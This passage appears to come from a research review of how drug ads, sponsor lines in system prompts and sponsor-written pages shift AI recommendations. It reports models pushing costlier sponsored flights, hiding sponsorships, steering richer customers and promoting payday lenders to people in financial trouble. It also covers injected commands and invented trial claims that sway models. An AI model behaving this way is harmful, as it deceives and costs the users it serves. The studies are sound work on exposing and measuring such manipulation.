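The ad made the models choose the drug 36% more often than at baseline, whereas in the better studies of doctors, a small payment raised prescribing of the drug by about 2% to 8%. This comparison is unfair to the models because the doctors' figures average over months of patients, most of whom came in long after the payment. A doctor who had to choose a drug while the sales representative was still talking might shift by much more than 8%.

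Averaging also distorts the models' odds ratio. If, hypothetically, a model chooses the advertised drug 10% of the time in one case and 60% in another without an ad, an ad that doubles the odds in each case raises those rates to 18% and 75%. The average rises from 35% to about 47%, an odds ratio of only 1.6, even though the ratio is 2 in each case. The real experiment's odds ratio of 1.69 combines models that barely changed their choices with models that reversed them completely, so it doesn't describe a typical model.

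An experiment on patients is in some ways a closer human comparison than the meals, because it involves ads and no gift. Eisenberg, Singh and Sood (2022), in *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, studied 2,874 people at risk of heart disease. Some watched five minutes of prescription drug ads, and others watched ads for other consumer products. The people who saw the drug ads were more likely to say they intended to do things such as switch medicines, and they thought better of drug companies. The study measured these intentions, which are weaker evidence than choices. If an ad is in the model's prompt and the patient also sees it, it could affect the decision through both the model's recommendation and what the patient asks the doctor for.

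### Models also follow suggestions that nobody paid for

Models may respond to drug ads simply because they respond to most relevant text in their context. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version read each case first on its own, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

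When an expert clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 points more often on average. All 21 versions improved, though a model could do this just by copying the clinician's list. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The results ranged from a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no drop for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

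The misleading lists also recommended harmful next steps. Of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning. So models can adopt dangerous suggestions from their context, though the drug ads did not clearly have that effect. A clinician's note may carry more authority than an ad, and an inexperienced doctor might suggest the same harmful steps.

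When the researchers argued for a wrong diagnosis, in 20 of the 21 versions a model was more likely to abandon the correct one for a plausible alternative than for a poor one. This fits with the effect of the drug ads, which shifted choices among suitable treatments much more than towards unsuitable ones.

Resistance to one kind of input doesn't predict resistance to another. Ads shifted recommendations most in Gemini models, but Gemini 3 Pro was among the hardest models to mislead with a clinician's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear response to ads, yet it abandoned the correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when a clinician asserted a plausible wrong one without explanation. That rate fell to 42.9% when the clinician gave an explanation. For GPT-5 without extra reasoning, an explanation raised the rate from 16.5% to 45.7%.

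An ad gives reasons for its suggestion, so these results could partly explain why ads changed the recommendations of OpenAI's models more than those of Anthropic's. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a suggestion without reasons as a clinician's judgement. Their experiments don't establish this, and it wouldn't explain the Gemini results.

### Does it matter if the drugs are equally good?

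Omar and colleagues found that the shift often happened among treatments that were all clinically appropriate. A patient loses nothing when an ad determines which of two drugs the model recommends if both work equally well, have the same side effects and cost the same, but real drugs rarely match that closely.

Cost is the clearest difference, because a drug can be appropriate and still cost many times more than an alternative. Companies have the most reason to advertise the drugs with the highest profit margins. The study did not measure costs, so it can't show how much money the shift would waste.

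Even without an ad in the prompt, models tend to favour more expensive drugs. A study in *Nature Health* by Sato and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, to recommend a product for a given disease and active ingredient. A single product received 97.5% of first choices on average, and the models tended to recommend brand-name drugs over generics, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's press release *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026). Yet each ingredient had 5.5 approved products on average, as Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*. In a simulation, replacing the products doctors actually prescribed with the models' choices added $55.6 million a year to drug costs, roughly eleven times the original total. Telling the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products helped only somewhat.

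The preferred products often had high visibility in Google searches and their own Wikipedia pages. Past marketing may therefore already affect a model's usual answer, although a popular drug would also be visible without marketing. A paired test measures how far an ad moves the model from that answer. The usual answer may be poor, so an ad for a cheap generic could improve the model's recommendations.

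Patients can also have their own reasons to choose between drugs that are equally effective on average. One blood-pressure drug may cause a cough and another swollen ankles, so a singer might reasonably avoid the first and a waiter the second. Patients are less likely to raise such a preference if an answer presents one drug as the natural choice without mentioning the ad or the alternatives. Jeannot advises doctors to ask the chatbot for alternatives and for the reasons behind its recommendation.

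A shift among equivalent drugs is worth a lot of money to drug companies because these drugs compete most directly. It would also reward advertising over lower prices or better trials. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to OpenAI figures in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If one in a thousand of them wanted help choosing between suitable drugs, and an ad in the context moved the answers by 12.6 percentage points, about 29,000 recommendations a week would change. When doctors have lunch with rival companies, their biases may partly cancel out, but a widely used model with one sponsor's ad in its context would push all of those patients towards the same drug.

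## What does a model do when its system prompt asks it to favour a sponsor?

Most models often favour the sponsor, even when this costs the user hundreds of dollars. In a test of 23 models, 18 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although a similar flight cost about half as much. Unlike an ad, an instruction in the system prompt can lead a model to recommend a product even if nothing in the context suggests that the product is good.

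### Why a system prompt carries authority

A model needs a way to handle conflicting instructions. If a pharmacy chain tells its chatbot to discuss only health, and a customer asks for help with a tax return, the chatbot can't satisfy both. *Just Ask for a Table* cites a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues to train models on an explicit ranking, with the system prompt above the user's message and text from tools below both.

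*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. In conflicts over disparaging a brand, 94.7% of responses broke no rule, while in tests with an injected command, 32.4% of responses fully adopted the command. The two tests differ in more than rank, but they suggest that a line in the system prompt works more reliably for a sponsor than a command hidden in a web page.

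Developers also train models to be honest and to avoid harming users, which limits an operator's authority. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay neutral between brands, which it says fits OpenAI's stated emphasis on honesty, minimising harm and user agency. It recommends that companies wanting to sell through AI use a separate, openly commercial agent. An airline website's chatbot could then promote particular flights, as long as it told customers why.

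### A flight that costs twice as much

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each model act as an assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost between $500 and $699. The other cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and was with an airline that the system prompt named as a sponsor.

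The researchers tested three wordings of the sponsorship line. One asked the model to prioritise displaying sponsors' flights, another asked it to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" them, and a third said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The wording made no significant difference to the results. The researchers drew the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

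Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of the two price ranges it cost $1,350 and the alternative cost $600, so it was more than twice as expensive.

Wu and colleagues report no trials without the sponsorship line, so their results have no baseline. They chose the sponsors at random, so any preference for particular airlines should cancel out. A model that ignored both sponsorship and price would therefore pick the sponsored flight about half the time, and a model that preferred lower prices would pick it less often. The instruction almost certainly caused rates like 83%. It probably explains most of Claude's 28% too, but measuring how much would require a baseline.

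Larger or newer models favoured the sponsor less in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly less in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, they favoured it more, especially when the customer was wealthier.

### Customers who sound rich

The system described each customer to the model as either privileged (a neurosurgeon, for example) or disadvantaged (a fast-food worker). On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of privileged customers and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 62 percentage points, while Claude 4.5 Opus had a gap of 2. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but the pair that fits the model's reported average and gap is 65% for privileged customers and 8% for disadvantaged ones.

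Wealth may not explain all of this, because the two groups also had different reasons to travel. The privileged customers were going to a concert, visiting friends or taking a holiday, while the disadvantaged ones had an urgent problem with work, family or an apartment. A model might recommend an expensive flight more readily for a holiday than for an emergency.

*Just Ask for a Table* provides better evidence that the customer's wealth affects how often a model recommends sponsored options, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the amount of money the prompt said the customer had from $5,000 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from about 71% to about 90%. The size of the operator's commission had little effect.

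The flights were similar, so the surgeon would have paid $750 more for very little. The pattern would make some sense if the expensive flight were better, because an extra $750 matters less to a surgeon than to a warehouse worker. Some models also recommended the sponsored flight to customers who could afford only the cheaper one. On average, models did this 21.4% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did it 82.3% of the time.

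Letting models reason before answering widened the gap between the two groups. It raised the rate for privileged customers by 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 28. It lowered the rate for disadvantaged customers by 9 points, but the 95% interval for that change includes zero.

Claude 4.5 Opus is an exception because, with extended thinking, it never recommended the sponsored flight to either group. Its average of 28% gives equal weight to trials with and without thinking, so the rate without thinking must have been about 56%. An operator that turns off extended thinking to save money could get very different advice from the same model.

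### Interrupting a purchase

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues had the customer ask to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight by name. The most helpful response was to book it. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and looked at how it described that flight. GPT-4o graded the responses.

| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Of those, described it more favourably | Of those, did not disclose the sponsorship |
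|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |

The ranges cover both types of customer and, where the paper reports them, both reasoning settings. They come from the paper's tables, which give a much higher rate of Claude bringing up the sponsored flight than the paper's text does.

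The researchers found no false statements about either flight. Most of the newer models also gave the price. This limits the harm, because a customer who sees $600 next to $1,350 can easily decline the more expensive flight. But Qwen-3 Next left out prices in up to 49% of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight.

Models left out the sponsorship much more often than the price. Across all models, 65% of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose that it was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship, but it almost never praised the sponsored flight either. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship more often and praised the flight nearly every time. It's not obvious which is worse for a customer, because disclosure helps most when the response also promotes the product.

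The system prompt didn't tell the models to disclose or hide the sponsorship, and the customer didn't ask, so the omission might reflect a general tendency to answer without mentioning the instructions behind the answer. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave models two conflicting personas. When models were asked directly whether the personas were compatible, 96% of responses raised the conflict in some form. When they were doing an ordinary task, half the responses didn't mention any tension. Models can therefore often identify a conflict that they leave out of their answers.

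### Homework help and payday loans

A third experiment used a system prompt that asked the model to promote certain companies only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the companies sold study help and the user asked for the answer to a maths problem. Every model tried to solve the problem, but some promoted a sponsor anyway, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of responses and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

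In the other version, the companies were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which offer payday loans. These are short-term, high-cost loans that can trap people in debt. The user asked what to do after gambling away their savings or running short of money for rent, a car repair or a younger brother's insulin.

Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of responses. The other nine models did so in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.1 promoted the lenders 71% of the time but never promoted the study services under the same wording, possibly because it could solve the maths problem itself but couldn't lend anyone money, so the loan looked more necessary.

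Again, there was no version without sponsors. Some models might mention payday loans to a person who urgently needs cash without being told to, but they would be less likely to name these two companies.

### The results hold up in other models

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each experiment had 100 trials per model.

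| Outcome | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 61% | 45% |
| Brought it up when the user had chosen another | 42% | 11% | 79% |
| Of those, did not disclose the sponsorship | 72% | 55% | 71% |
| Promoted a study service | 68% | 58% | 4% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The average depends on which model grades the answers, and was 65% and 71% with two other graders. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to privileged customers, but only three of the gaps were statistically significant on their own.

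One result did not replicate. GPT-3.5 Turbo interrupted 11% of bookings, compared with 73% to 86% in the original study. The difference is too large to be random variation, so some detail of the set-up or the model must have changed. The main finding about recommendations is more reliable than any individual figure.

The researchers counted the open-weight models as promoting payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models in 200 of 200. But they counted any response containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans counted as promotion. They checked 30 random replies by hand and concluded that such mistakes affected fewer than 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to show that, because it would contain no mistakes about one time in five even if 5% of replies were miscounted. The true rate of promotion is probably very high but somewhat below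 96%.

### Obedience or bias?

Travel writer Gary Leff argues in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the flight study only shows that models follow instructions, and that this is good for safety. He also points out that the cheapest flight on this route isn't always the best one, and that the study doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude are steering real customers. He is right about real customers, because Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves. Their results show only what an operator could do with these models.

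Wu and colleagues say their prompts only encouraged models to recommend the sponsored flight. A model could recommend the cheaper one without disobeying the prompt, so they treat each model's choice as its default way of resolving the conflict.

This is only partly convincing. "Please prioritize" is a common polite way to give an order, and models learn from text in which people treat such requests as orders. In the trials without reasoning, the model also had to give only its suggestion, so it couldn't show the customer both flights and say which airline is a sponsor, as a fair travel agent might.

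Obedience can't explain everything. The same instruction had different effects for a neurosurgeon and a warehouse worker, so something besides the operator's request was influencing the models. The payday-loan prompt is stronger evidence because it limited promotion to cases where the user would benefit. A model that followed it closely would rarely recommend a predatory lender to someone who had just gambled away their savings. Claude 4.5 Opus's results show that a model given this prompt can avoid promoting the lenders. The other models responded much more to the request for promotion than to the condition attached to it.

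The flight results therefore mostly measure how far models obey an operator at the customer's expense, while the loan results show poor judgement about when to obey. The distinction matters for assigning blame and finding a remedy, since an operator can delete a line from its system prompt in seconds, but the customer pays the extra $750 either way.

It also means that a model's resistance to ads is weak evidence that it will resist operators. Drug ads had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet Claude 4.5 Opus, from the same generation, often chose the sponsored flight when it answered without extended thinking. None of these system-prompt experiments asked a model to favour a drug, so we don't know how a pharmacy chain's chatbot would respond to the patient with two blood-pressure drugs.

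People respond to chatbots that promote products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book, some using ordinary search and others using a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored titles. Li (2026) reports in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* that the two experiments involved 2,012 people and that the chatbot led many more of them to select a sponsored book. The participants weren't significantly less willing to keep their book rather than take $1, so it isn't clear that the persuasion left them worse off, but a bad loan would cost them far more than a book they didn't much want.

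### Newer models and subtler instructions

Newer models have replaced most of those in the flight test. In September 2026, Li tested one of the newer models, GPT-6 Sol, on a less obvious form of influence. GPT-6 Sol wrote one question for a simulated shopper choosing between two products. A separate recommender, which was not told which product had a sponsor, then chose a product based on the shopper's answer.

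| Instruction to GPT-6 Sol | Sponsored product chosen (40 cases) |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful difference between the products | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but remain helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The explicit instruction worked because an honest answer to a one-sided question can mislead. Suppose headphones A have better sound, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The recommender asks a shopper who cares most about sound only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender picks B. Nothing in the conversation is false, and the recommendation follows from the answer.

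The mild instruction changed nothing, which fits the view that models mostly do what operators ask and don't help a sponsor without being asked. But it only mentioned a commercial interest and asked the model to stay helpful, whereas Wu and colleagues' flight test asked models to favour the sponsor. GPT-6 Sol might still recommend the expensive flight if given that stronger instruction. Li's 40 cases also share one simple template, so they cover little of what a real shopping assistant does.

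The role an operator gives the model may also matter. Li cites a 2026 paper by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, which varied the party that a shopping agent represents. According to its subtitle, role assignment "induces sponsorship bias". If so, a line such as "you are the store's sales assistant" could bias recommendations without mentioning a sponsor.

Some recent models favour sponsored products even when the sponsorship appears only on the shopping page. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol-low chose the best product in 100% of purchases, but in only 63.3% when sponsored slots appeared near the top of the search results. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. Obedience to the operator can't easily explain that increase, although the prominent position may have mattered more than the sponsorship.

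Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, found much weaker effects in 17 open-weight models. Moving a more expensive option to the top of the page and labelling it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" barely changed what the models booked. Liu's agents had standing instructions to take the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, which leaves far less room to favour a sponsor than a request for a good flight does.

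## How far can sponsor-written documents shift a recommendation?

When competing products look alike, one sponsor-written description can turn a product that a model almost never recommends into its usual choice. The effect shrinks when the products clearly differ in quality or when rivals use the same tactic. Most of the evidence comes from shopping experiments, so it applies only indirectly to the patient with two blood-pressure drugs.

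### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose the patient asks a chatbot that can search the web. The software turns the question into one or more search queries. A search system finds and ranks matching pages, and the software copies the top few into the model's context. The model then generates an answer that names a drug.

The drug's maker can influence several of these steps. It can write pages that match what patients are likely to ask, so that the search finds them, and try to get them ranked highly. It can also repeat the same claim on many pages and choose wording that makes the drug sound better than its rival.

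The wording in a sponsor-written document may be honest marketing, such as a description of a real trial, or an invented claim of authority, such as a trial that never took place. Vague phrases like "clinically proven" fall between the two. A page can also contain hidden instructions to the model (prompt injection).

### Getting into the context

Shopping questions trigger searches far more often than general ones. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), the assistant split 18 of 23 commercial prompts into several searches, compared with 2 of 55 informational prompts.

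Brands also appear much more often in answers that cite their websites. All 30 GPT answers that cited a brand's own site named the brand, but only 9.5% of the other 169 did. For Gemini, the rates were 73.8% and 8.2%. These figures don't show that the citation caused the mention, because a question that suits a brand makes both more likely. Brands can appear in an answer without any citation. For one organisation, 30 of 40 runs that cited no sources named the same competitor.

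Retrieval can completely determine whether a model recommends a product. For a small experiment in *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) built a simple retrieval system for ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the system passed all ten descriptions to the model, the model recommended the well-known brand every time. When the system passed on only the five that best matched the question, the well-known brand was not among them, and the model never recommended it.

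Commercial search engines use many more signals than this system did, so a famous brand would probably drop out of their results less often. Persuasive wording had little effect at this step. When Chu and Hou added an invented clinical claim to one unknown brand's description, its match with the question barely improved. But when all ten descriptions were in the context, the models chose that brand 81% of the time.

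Sponsors could also pay for retrieval directly. Researchers have proposed auctions that pick ads for each part of an answer based on relevance and the advertiser's bid. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no company that had disclosed selling places in a live product's generated text through an open auction.

### Position matters more than style

In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting web pages so that AI answers feature them more prominently. They tested changes such as adding statistics, quotations or a more authoritative tone, and reported that visibility rose by up to 40%.

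*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects in a larger test, with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents on six subjects. It measured how many places rewriting a document moved it up the order of citations in an answer. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of the 60 combinations of method and subject in the results showed a significant gain (the paper's text gives the total as 54). With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did.

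They then moved the document to a different position in the context without changing the text. The table shows the average number of places gained with GPT-4o-mini.

| Position in the context | Retail products | Video games | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| 2nd | 1.78 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 3rd | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| 4th | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
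| 5th | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| 10th | −0.78 | −0.64 | −1.02 | −1.29 |
| Best rewriting method, position unchanged | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first two or three positions. For retail products, the top position gives almost eight times the benefit of the best rewriting method, which put a short summary at the start of the page. Some rewriting did harm, such as adding statistics to pages on debate topics, which moved them down 0.8 places on average.

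Puerto and colleagues trace the disagreement with the 2024 study to that study's main measure, the share of the answer's words that discussed a page. An answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. The 2024 study's scores also generally fell when adjusted for position. A sponsor might still value a longer description, since it could persuade the reader, but it doesn't show that the model favours the product.

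### What shopping agents choose

Citation order is only a rough guide to what a model recommends. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) directly measured which products models choose. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so the effects they found are causal.

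All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed across columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised the rate at which Claude chose it about fivefold, from 4.5%. The position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced them. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row before an update and the top row after it, so a position that helps a sponsor in one version may not help in the next.

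The models chose advertised products slightly less often and products endorsed by the shop much more often. The table's baseline is a product that the model chose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label and move it to the top row | About 25% | About 20% | About 11% |

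The last row is a rough calculation from the study's estimates, and it ignores the product that has to move down. It suggests that with Claude and GPT-4.1, a paid place at the top gains much more than the label loses, but that it gains little with Gemini. It also supports the suspicion that the prominent slots in *CAVEAT*, more than the sponsorship, led GPT-5.6-Sol-low to buy inferior products.

Rewriting worked better here than in Puerto and colleagues' test. A second model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Eighteen of the 24 combinations of model and product category showed no significant change. In the other six, the product's share rose by between 9 and 24 points, and these account for about nine-tenths of the average gain.

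The most likely reason for the difference is that the rewriting was targeted. The second model had information on the competing products and their market shares, so it could infer what the buyer was responding to, while Puerto and colleagues applied the same general recipes to every page. A sponsor that can test many versions of a page and keep the best one might therefore do much better than the averages suggest.

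### An unknown brand with an invented trial

In their main experiments, Chu and Hou tested how far one false claim could shift a model's recommendation. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the product descriptions directly, without a search step. With ten identical products, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials.

This preference for a familiar name was strong only when the products were otherwise identical. In head-to-head comparisons, an unknown brand with the same specifications won about 4% to 6% of the time. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, it won 64% of the time on average, but the rate differed widely between models. It was 92% with GPT-4o-mini and only 22% with Claude.

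Chu and Hou then kept the specifications identical and added marketing language to the unknown brand's description. This language included authority claims, such as invented clinical evidence, and social proof, such as customer testimonials.

| Language added (moderate strength) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claims | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
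| Social proof | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Scarcity ("limited stock") | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |

Authority claims raised the unknown brand's recommendation rate from about 4% to 73%, far more than the 12.6 points that a labelled drug ad added. Identical products are the easiest case for a sponsor because only the claim distinguishes them in the context. Chu and Hou estimate that the claims were worth as much as a 15% price cut.

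Stronger authority claims didn't always raise the unknown brand's rate. With Claude, the rate rose from 14% for subtle claims to 55% for moderate ones, then fell to 9% for aggressive ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it kept rising, from 15% to 69% to 93%. With Gemini, it rose from 12% to nearly 100% at moderate strength and stayed there. Exaggeration may have made the claims less believable to Claude, but three levels of strength are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

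Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models whose drug choices did not clearly change after an ad. The ads carried labels and promoted drugs the model could already assess from its training, while the skincare claims looked like ordinary product information about brands it had never encountered.

The experiments deliberately used invented claims to find the upper limit, so the results don't show that honest marketing is this powerful. But a model that can't check a trial must rely almost entirely on its wording, and an invented trial can use the same wording as a real one.

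### When rivals make the same claims

Other companies will soon copy a tactic that works. Chu and Hou returned to the set of ten products and increased the number of unknown brands making authority claims.

| Unknown brands making claims | Well-known brand recommended | Average share for each brand making claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
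| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to make a claim received most of the recommendations. When all nine brands made claims, the claims no longer distinguished them, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. But any brand that stopped would still have been at a disadvantage, because unknown brands without claims were never recommended in 1,414 trials where other brands made them.

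Puerto and colleagues found the same pattern with the rewriting methods that did help. The average gain shrank as more documents used them and approached zero when every document did. Competing sponsors can therefore cancel out each other's gains. In Chu and Hou's experiment, though, the best-known brand won, and it was not necessarily the best product.

These experiments vary the number of competing sponsors. For a single company that publishes ten pages about one drug, the closest evidence is about repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that when sources conflicted, the models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information reversed this preference. A drug company could exploit this by placing the same claim on many sites, even if none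 is especially trustworthy.

Schuster also proposes a method that reduces the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. Repetition is sometimes informative, since ten independent trials that agree are better evidence than one. A model would need information about whether the pages have independent origins, which copied marketing text rarely provides.

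### Popularity claims, endorsements and hidden instructions

Tang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) that similar claims can also lead models to choose a worse option. In their shopping test, one product met all the shopper's requirements and each of the others missed exactly one. They added a claim to one of the worse products and measured how often the model still picked the best one.

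| Added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sales figures | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| A prestigious brand | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| A flash sale or low stock | 86.5% → 84.0% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |
| A command to choose it | 86.5% → 40.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 88.0% |

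Sales figures lowered accuracy most consistently, by at least 18 points for every model. Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any change varies from 72.0% to 93.5% between rows. The urgency claims had almost no effect on three of the four models, which fits Chu and Hou's finding that sales pressure mostly doesn't affect models but anything that looks like evidence does.

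The last row covers embedded instructions, whose effect depended heavily on the model. The command more than halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro became slightly more accurate, perhaps because the command made the product look suspicious. But when Tang and colleagues had models choose between job applicants, a made-up endorsement from an authority cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 41.5%. Training a model to reject commands in web pages can still leave it vulnerable to plausible false claims.

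The effect depended on how close the options were in quality. When the worse applicants met two of the employer's three criteria, an endorsement reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When they met only one, its accuracy stayed at about 99%. The drug ads likewise shifted choices mostly among suitable treatments. Sponsor text is therefore most likely to change a recommendation when the best option is only slightly better, which is also when a patient is least likely to notice the mistake.

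### Do models discount interested sources?

A sensible reader trusts a drug company's page less than an independent review. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models do the same, using a formula from psychology for what a speaker with mixed motives wants:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

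Here $a$ is something the listener might do, such as buying a product. $R_L$ is how much the listener gains from it and $R_S$ is how much the speaker gains. The speaker's benevolence, $\lambda$, runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker recommends whatever makes the total large, and a rational listener uses the recommendation to infer the speaker's reasons for making it. If a stranger earns $1,000 from a sale, the listener learns little from the recommendation about whether the product is good, because the stranger would probably have recommended it anyway.

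The researchers wrote short scenarios in finance, property and medicine in which someone recommended a product to the user. They varied how close that person was to the user and how much the person stood to earn. They asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how attractive the payment was and how good the product seemed, and compared the product ratings with the formula's predictions. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.79 and 0.91 for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models did worse, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33.

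The match almost disappeared with real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B the same questions. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Long transcripts generally gave a worse match than short ones, which suggests that the rest of the text led the models to give less weight to the speaker's motives.

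A near-zero correlation doesn't mean the models believed the ads, since a model that gave every advertised product the same low rating would produce one too. Every YouTube speaker was being paid, so the incentives probably varied less than in the scenarios, and that alone would weaken the correlation. Still, the result shows that a model which handles a textbook conflict of interest well may not apply the same reasoning to a real sales pitch.

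Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped a little. All 12 correlations rose, but none went above 0.31. Tang and colleagues had more success with a warning in GPT-4o's system prompt to beware of bias and focus on quality. High sales figures then lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5. Models can therefore discount an interested source more than they usually do, but only if the operator tells them to, and an operator that earns money from the sponsor has little reason to do that.

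### Advertising inside agents' tools

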